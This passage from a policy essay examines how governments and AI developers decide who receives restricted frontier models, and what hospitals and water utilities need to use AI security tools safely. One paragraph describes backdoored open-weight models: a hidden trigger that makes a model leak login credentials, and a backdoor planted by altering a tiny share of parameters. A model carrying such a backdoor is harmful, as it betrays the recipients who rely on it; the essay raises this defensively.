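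Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control listing the technical features it considers dangerous. Every developer would then know in advance when it needed a licence. This would be fairer than a private letter to one company, but the department would still need a convincing legal basis for treating access as an export.

### How the government picked the partners

Little is publicly known about how organisations got onto the Annex A list. The Commerce Department assessed the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, and Lutnick concluded that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described those partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Reddie (2026) wrote that they included major US companies and government agencies. In its announcements, Anthropic neither names them nor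 explains why the government chose them over other Glasswing members.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so a hospital that had spent months meeting Anthropic's security requirements could lose access without having broken any of them.

Foreign partners waited longest. On 30 June, the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos to the other Glasswing partners at home and abroad, although it no longer needed an export licence to do so. Anthropic had good reasons to stay on good terms with officials, but this also shows how a government can influence access after it has given up legal control.

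OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. At the government's request, but without a public order, it launched the model on 26 June to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved. OpenAI's wording is weaker, since a company can share a list of names without asking permission, and it leaves open whether the government could have removed a name.

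The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later. It argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary. This is plausible, though OpenAI presented the limited launch as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, calling the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

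### A framework that few people have read

The executive order was supposed to provide that repeatable process. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

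Some details of the White House's plan to vet AI models have leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, after a White House meeting with large technology companies, that open models would be exempt from the review. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) says that developers would host models under review in secure environments and restrict their own employees' use for 30 days. This account is second-hand, summarising an Axios report based on three unnamed sources, and the final text may differ.

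If open models were exempt, the review would oddly cover models that a provider can withdraw but not those that nobody can recall. The exemption makes some sense if open models are less capable, and also because the government cannot choose trusted partners for a model that anyone can get. But if an open model matched the covered ones at hacking, the government would have given up its only chance to test it before an irreversible release.

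By September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that the companies that had read it were large, while most open-source developers had missed the preview. The White House had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

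On 4 October, Trump put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult critical infrastructure providers, among others. Utilities could use the consultation to explain what they need, but it would not give them a right to apply.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments by providers covers how the government will choose recipients.

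A small operator or foreign government that wants a restricted model therefore has to start with the developer. The US government regularly helps choose who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access tier, but neither the order nor the public record of the June decisions gives them a procedure for applying to the US government directly or for finding out why it refused.

### Who should decide, and how openly

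Governments have advantages over developers in choosing recipients. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service has broken into a company's network, while the developer has only the company's application. A government can also compare models from competing developers and intervene when one of them has a commercial reason to ignore a risk. Governments are also less likely than developers to refuse an applicant for being a business rival.

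Even critics of the June decisions want the government involved. On 3 August, five U.S. senators wrote that the government could not be passive after the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and transparent law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. These critics object mainly to how the government acted.

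Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to look harmless on it, and foreign services would learn which abilities worry the agency most. The standards that recipients must meet don't need the same secrecy. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that a utility must have phishing-resistant logins and a person who reads the logs. Anthropic already publishes rules of this kind.

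Secret criteria make favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives only one political party early access to a model before an election, or holds back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. The Anthropic case adds to suspicion of favouritism because the government had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

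None of this proves that the June letter was retaliation, since Amazon's report offers another explanation. But without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it was retaliation, and an official who acted in good faith can't prove it.

The senators also fear that unpredictable restrictions will drive customers and allies to Chinese models. They mention that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is weak evidence because it reflects what investors expected, not what hospitals or ministries did. In their more concrete example, from July, Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because the safeguards on US models got in the way. That is a different problem, which better access for vetted defenders would address, whoever did the vetting.

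Unpublished rules do the most harm to organisations with little safety capacity. A large bank can send lawyers to Washington to ask what officials want. The water utility may have $20,000 to spend on security this year, which could go towards better logins, an outside test or training somebody to monitor its network. If it doesn't know which of these would count towards trusted status, it may choose the wrong one and fail to qualify. A published list would let the utility work through the requirements one at a time, and let CISA direct its help to any the utility could not meet alone.

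Much of the debate about reform concerns developers. The senators asked the administration to explain how an affected company would receive notice, present technical evidence and appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. These protections would have helped Anthropic in June, but they would do little for a rural hospital left off a list of trusted partners. The hospital would need a written reason for the refusal, a description of what it had to fix and a date when it could reapply.

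## What a recipient needs to keep a system safe

A recipient that passes a gate on the day of a transfer may fail it a year later if the technician who learned the system has left, the grant has run out and the software is two versions behind. Before the transfer, a provider should find out how the recipient will maintain the system after the provider's engineers leave.

Among other things, a recipient needs ordinary cybersecurity. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), a post from the US agency that coordinates cybersecurity for the health sector, recommends that hospitals start with a second proof of identity at login, an inventory of equipment, prompt patching and a plan for responding to incidents. The inventory matters for AI because a hospital that doesn't know what is on its network can't tell what an AI system there could reach.

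### Seven tests

The tests below cover what a recipient needs beyond the basics. Each requires evidence that a provider can check, because a recipient that wants the model has a strong incentive to promise that it can keep it safe.

| Test | Question for the recipient | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Who can run and check the system when its main user is away? | Two named people who have each done the job unaided |
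| Money | Who pays in the year after the grant ends? | A line in an approved budget |
| Updates | How soon does a patch reach the system? | The dates of the last three patches |
| Monitoring | Who reads the logs, and how often? | Staff find a test entry that the provider has placed in them |
| Incident reporting | Whom do staff tell, and how quickly? | A practice report, made at night |
| Stopping | Can staff switch the system off and work without it? | A timed drill |
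| Provider withdrawal | What will the recipient use instead? | A fallback that staff have used in the past year |

A recipient can fail the money test without noticing during a free trial, because it isn't yet paying the running costs. Suppose the small-town water utility has $20,000 a year for security. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Mythos Preview, the large software review described earlier costs $3,750. Four reviews a year would cost $15,000 and leave $5,000 for fixing what they found, while one review would leave $16,250. The utility would probably be safer with one review, but during a free trial it would have no reason to stop at one.

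Whether a recipient reports incidents depends on what it expects to happen when it does. Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully, two doctors who run a healthcare cybersecurity centre at the University of California San Diego, often can't get hospitals to share data with them. According to TechTarget's *A clinical approach*, the hospitals worry about their reputations, fines and lawsuits. A utility that expected to lose the model whenever it admitted a mistake would have a similar reason to keep quiet. The provider could promise to help recipients that report problems promptly, and suspend access only for those that hide problems or cannot contain them.

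### A sample schedule for the water utility

This schedule applies the tests to the utility, assuming the utility uses the flaw-finding model through a hosted scanner that reports flaws but cannot change anything in the plant. The periods and pass marks are illustrative.

| Stage | What the utility does | Gate to the next stage | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (1 month) | Lists its controllers, secures its logins and names two people to run the scanner | The list is complete, and staff have run the plant by hand for a shift | None; the trial waits until the utility is ready |
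| Trial on copied data (3 months) | Scans copies of its controller programs, without real passwords, in which the manufacturer has planted 20 flaws | The scanner finds at least 16, and both people can explain which to fix first | Return to preparation if live passwords or network details turn up in the copies |
| Supervised use (6 months) | Scans its current programs; a security firm checks every finding and lends equipment for testing fixes | Staff and the firm agree on 45 of the last 50 findings, the utility has dealt with every serious flaw within 30 days, and next year's budget is approved | Return to the trial if a fix disrupts the plant or an outsider gets into the account |
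| Routine use | Scans at intervals it can afford; staff handle ordinary findings and call the firm about hard ones | A yearly renewal, after staff repeat the shutdown drill and use the fallback for a day | Return to supervised use if a trained person leaves without a replacement, logs go unread for two weeks, or a serious flaw waits more than 30 days |

Twenty planted flaws make a rough test. A scanner that finds 90 per cent of such flaws would pass about 96 per cent of the time, but one that finds only 60 per cent would still pass about 5 per cent of the time. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. This is one reason to keep the security firm involved for another six months.

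Stepping back to an earlier stage should be normal. The utility has done nothing wrong when one of its two trained people resigns, and it can return to routine use as soon as a replacement has learned the job. If stepping back meant losing the scanner altogether, staff would be tempted to leave their former colleague's name on the form.

On this schedule, a six-month pilot, the length of Project Watershed 250, would end two months into supervised use. The utility would lose its outside help while it still needed somebody to check every finding. A programme that can pay for only six months might do better to put fewer utilities through the whole schedule.

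Health researchers already plan to introduce AI in similar steps. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* describes a US programme to build AI agents that adjust heart patients' medication and appointments without a cardiologist's oversight. The hospital group Kaiser Permanente will use randomised trials and shadow mode, in which software runs alongside the usual care without affecting it. Stanford University is building a second AI system to catch unsafe recommendations. A single waterworks cannot run a randomised trial, but a security firm that serves 200 waterworks could give the scanner to half of them at first and compare how quickly the two groups fixed their flaws.

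### Triage, translation and distribution

Few small utilities could complete such a schedule without help. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that access to a model does little for "trailing-edge organizations" such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These run critical systems or hold sensitive data, but they chronically underinvest in security and must compete with banks for the few specialists available. Such organisations got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce. As AI makes attacks cheaper, attackers can afford to go after smaller targets.

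Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone. They want governments to use that time as the United States did in Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, and they propose three steps.

*Triage* means deciding whom to help first. One way is to improve the tools of security firms and cloud companies that already serve thousands of customers. Another is to start with the sectors where failure would do the most harm: energy, water, transport and communications. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider recovery time, since a well-protected part of the power grid might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days to restore. Software that many sectors share deserves early attention too.

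*Translation* turns a model into a tool that a particular kind of organisation can use. National laboratories could supply digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real control systems, so developers can test a tool without risking a working plant. Operators would report problems, developers would improve the tool, and people would keep control of critical decisions until the tool has proved reliable. Security companies have little incentive to do this for small, scattered customers, so governments could fund the work directly or promise to buy tools that meet a set standard.

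*Distribution* means getting the finished tool into use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest placing engineers with the operators and mention a proposal for a national service scheme, modelled on AmeriCorps, that would train people and send them to organisations that can't afford to hire them. Allied countries would need the same help, because their utilities would find an account and free credit as hard to use as American utilities would.

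*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the diagnosis. It finds that small firms and utilities often lack money, expertise and urgency, and says they will probably need pressure as well as funding and technical help. Ee and Kraprayoon's proposals do less to address the lack of urgency. An embedded engineer can install a scanner, but the flaws will remain if the town council sees no reason to pay for repairs.

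The comparison with vaccines also makes the task look too easy, because a vaccinated person has little more to do, while a utility with a new scanner must deal with its findings for as long as the scanner is in use. Time is also short, because Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months. Triage by reach is the fastest option, since a security firm can add a model to a service its customers already have. Building new tools for each sector will probably take much longer.

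### UPGRADE and the evidence from hospitals

Hospitals are slow to install security updates because their security teams are short of staff and clinicians put updates off for fear of disrupting their work. Critical updates to hospital equipment take 491 days on average to install, according to an equipment maker's announcement reported in Hodson (2026), *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*.

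Finding flaws faster would not shorten that delay, and could lengthen it by adding to the queue. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida says that thin margins make advanced security tools hard to afford, and that hospitals can't easily take clinical systems offline. Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health wants time set aside for same-day patching. This is sensible, but doctors and ward managers would have to agree to the interruptions.

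The US programme UPGRADE tries to make updates to hospital equipment quicker and safer. ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, launched it in 2024. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* describes an initial commitment of up to $43 million to ten teams, with payments that depend on the teams meeting milestones. The agency wants every hospital, including small rural ones, to be able to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months.

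Several teams are building simulated hospitals. The Georgia Institute of Technology has up to $12 million to model whole hospital networks with three health systems in Georgia. Staff could use the simulation to test whether a patch would interfere with an MRI scanner before installing it on the real network. Northeastern University is building digital twins of devices across a hospital system. Siemens Healthineers has a $6.9 million first phase to simulate patients and staff as well as machines, so that a hospital can find the least disruptive time for an update.

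There are few results so far. TechTarget's *Georgia Tech builds network sandbox to test hospital cyber defenses* describes that project as in the first year of about three. Galois, a company leading another team, held a hackathon where all ten teams worked on combining their tools, using problems based on real hospital networks. The hackathon was progress towards a joint product, but it does not show that any hospital now installs updates sooner.

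ARPA-H's *Modern Cyber Defenses* reports a result from a related programme, DIGIHEALS. In a simulated cyberattack at a small hospital, staff used a mobile kit called CRASHCART to set up a working network for a 20-bed emergency department in 33 minutes and 54 seconds. This was a single rehearsed exercise, and the agency calls the time a record, so an unprepared hospital should expect to take longer. Such a drill is still useful evidence for a gate because anyone can repeat it and compare the times.

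CRASHCART restores a network after an attack. It is harder to establish whether training, grants or tools reduce the number of successful attacks, and ARPA-H's accounts of the two programmes contain no measurements of this. Dameff and Tully say that hospitals severely lack evidence about which security measures work best. CSIS similarly finds that AI has achieved its strongest defensive results in controlled or pilot settings. A funder could cheaply gather some of this evidence by recording how long each recipient takes to install updates before the help starts and again a year after it ends.

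### Duties that pass to whoever holds the weights

A hospital or utility that takes the weights of a model also takes over work that a hosting provider would have done. In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published guidance on this for companies that run open-weight models, which Scovetta (2026), in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, introduced. Most of it applies equally to a named recipient of a private copy. Together with RAND's advice on protecting weights, it gives the holder these duties:

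- *Checking the file.* The holder verifies the file's signature, and records a missing signature as an unresolved risk.
- *Assessing the use.* Somebody has to decide what the model is for, what could go wrong there, and what evidence would show that it is safe enough.
- *Testing after changes.* Retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards while it performs its usual tasks as well as before.
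- *Running the safeguards.* These include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on who may use the model and how much, and human oversight.
- *Following the news.* The holder watches for newly reported weaknesses, new kinds of misuse and changes at the sites that distribute the model, and acts quickly because attackers read the same reports.
- *Guarding the weights.* RAND recommends isolated storage and regular scans of the systems that manage them.

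The first duty matters because a tampered model can look normal. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Alibaba model. The trigger caused the model to leak a project's login credentials. In another experiment, researchers planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. A utility that tested such a model on ordinary requests would probably not notice the backdoor.

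Model signing, which the Coalition for Secure AI promotes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), cannot show that the original developer was careful or honest. The security company F5 Labs points out that most developers of open-weight models do not disclose their training data, so a recipient may have a genuine copy of a model with a hidden fault.

*Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that each duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant choice. Developers would answer for training and release, distributors for the integrity of files, and those who build a model into a product for what it can access and which actions need approval. Users would answer for deliberate misuse. This is a fair way to divide blame, but a weak recipient may control a choice without having the skill to make it. A waterworks that owns its server decides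 who can log in, even if nobody there knows how to set the permissions. A transfer agreement should therefore name a person or firm able to carry out each duty and specify who pays them.

### Giving tools instead of models

A provider can spare a recipient some of this work by giving it a tool. A customer of Claude Security, for example, doesn't have to protect model weights, because the scanner uses a hosted model. Tools can also help a recipient that holds a model. Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute, runs tests on models and scores the answers. Small filter models screen a larger model's inputs and outputs.

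| What the recipient gets | What it saves | Expertise it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted code scanner | Running a model and searching code by hand | Judging whether a finding is real and installing the fix without stopping a pump |
| Evaluation software | Writing the program that runs and records the tests | Some programming, and enough knowledge of the job to write realistic tests and interpret the scores |
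| A filter model | Reading every request and answer | Setting how strict the filter is, reviewing what it blocks and updating it |
| The weights of a model | Sending sensitive data to a provider | All the duties listed above |

The scanner requires the least from its user, but someone must still check its reports critically. The maintainer of cURL judged that more than half of the Glasswing reports he analysed did not describe vulnerabilities. He knew the code far better than a waterworks technician knows the inside of a controller, so a technician would probably find such reports harder to assess.

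With ready-made tests, an organisation needs less skill to evaluate a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Nvidia released Model Risk Bench in December 2026. The package combines shared definitions of risk with tests and further training to correct the weaknesses the tests reveal. A hospital could use it to choose between two models. It would still have to write tests for its own work, such as one that checks whether a model confuses two drugs with similar names.

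Filters produce false alarms, which take up staff time. Suppose hospital staff send a model 10,000 requests a month, of which 10 are harmful. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will catch nine harmful requests and flag about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten alarms will be false. If nobody has time to review them, staff will lose patience with the model or ask someone to turn the filter off.

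In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and others founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open defensive software that companies and governments can install in their own data centres. Microsoft's contribution, MDASH, coordinates several AI agents that search code for flaws. El Economista's *Anthropic responde a alianza para impulsar modelos de pesos abiertos* (2026) reports Nvidia's argument that security teams need to inspect their systems, adapt them in an emergency and keep sensitive data on private networks.

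Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open weights give users more control but denied that they inherently favour defenders over attackers. His doubts are well founded for organisations with little safety capacity. A utility benefits from being free to inspect and adapt a system only if it has a team that can do both, or a firm that does the work for it.

### When the provider withdraws

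In June 2026, recipients around the world lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when a US export order led Anthropic to switch them off. Fable's users waited almost three weeks to get it back. In July, The National Law Review noted that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions. Both models were only three days old when they were switched off, so probably few customers had rebuilt their work around them, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. A hospital that had relied on a model for two years would have had much more to lose.

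At a G7 summit lunch in June attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access to American AI "from one day to the next", it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their products. The companies could lose business because a customer that fears losing a service may choose a worse one that it can keep.

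The National Law Review describes a pattern of US restrictions arriving quickly and being reversed slowly or through the courts. The June suspension also arrived quickly, but the government lifted it within three weeks without a court ruling. Customers could not have known it would be short, and a recipient planning for another suspension can't assume that it will be.

The provider's power to revoke access conflicts most with the recipient's need for continuity when a contract treats all reasons for withdrawing access alike. A provider must be able to close an account at once when it finds a thief using it, but it doesn't need to act as fast when it retires an old model, raises its prices or leaves a market. A contract could allow immediate suspension for theft or misuse, limited where possible to the affected accounts and the riskiest functions, and require 90 days' notice for commercial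 decisions. The provider would then have to run some models for longer than it wanted to.

How much notice a recipient needs depends on how long it takes to change systems:

Gap in service = time needed to switch − notice received

If the utility needs 60 days to choose and test another scanner, it would have no gap with 90 days' notice, a 30-day gap with 30 days' notice, and a 60-day gap if a government order came with no notice. In June, a customer that started looking for a replacement on the first day would have had Fable back long before finding one. A fallback is therefore little help in a sudden withdrawal unless the recipient has already set it up and tested it.

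Some recipients hardly need a fallback for when their model is unavailable. If a utility that uses a model to scan for flaws loses it for three weeks, the pumps keep running and the next scan is late. The utility could spend the time on flaws it already knows about. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first would have trouble within minutes, so it needs both a second system and a paper procedure that nurses have practised. A provider should ask each recipient what would stop working in the first hour, day and month without the model, and advise against uses for which the recipient has no answer.

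An open-weight model on the recipient's own machine makes a good fallback because nobody can switch it off from outside. OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* describes how Hugging Face fell back on one after the July break-in. But Hugging Face specialises in AI models. A waterworks could not set one up in the middle of an attack, and keeping one ready would bring all the duties of holding weights. The waterworks could instead ask its security firm to keep one model ready for all the firm's customers.

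Hiring a second supplier helps only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. Suppose each of two hosted services has a 5 per cent chance of cutting the recipient off in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. If three of those five percentage points come from the risk of a government order covering both companies, the chance is just over 3 per cent. Using two American providers therefore protects a foreign hospital if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but much less if the US government orders a cut-off.

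A Chinese model would spread that risk but bring others. The National Law Review warns that a business subject to US export controls can violate them by how it uses a Chinese model. China has also considered restricting foreign access to its models. According to the Review, no third country has a frontier model. France's Mistral comes closest, and many national projects build on American or Chinese models. The UAE's K2 Think, for example, is based on Alibaba's Qwen.

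Canada's national AI strategy treats open-source AI as an alternative to depending on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). This is reasonable for tasks that don't need the strongest model, such as summarising letters or checking controller settings for common mistakes. A copy that a hospital has already downloaded will keep working if the model developer's country stops further exports, but the hospital will then need another source of security fixes. It should identify that source before it relies on the copy for daily work.
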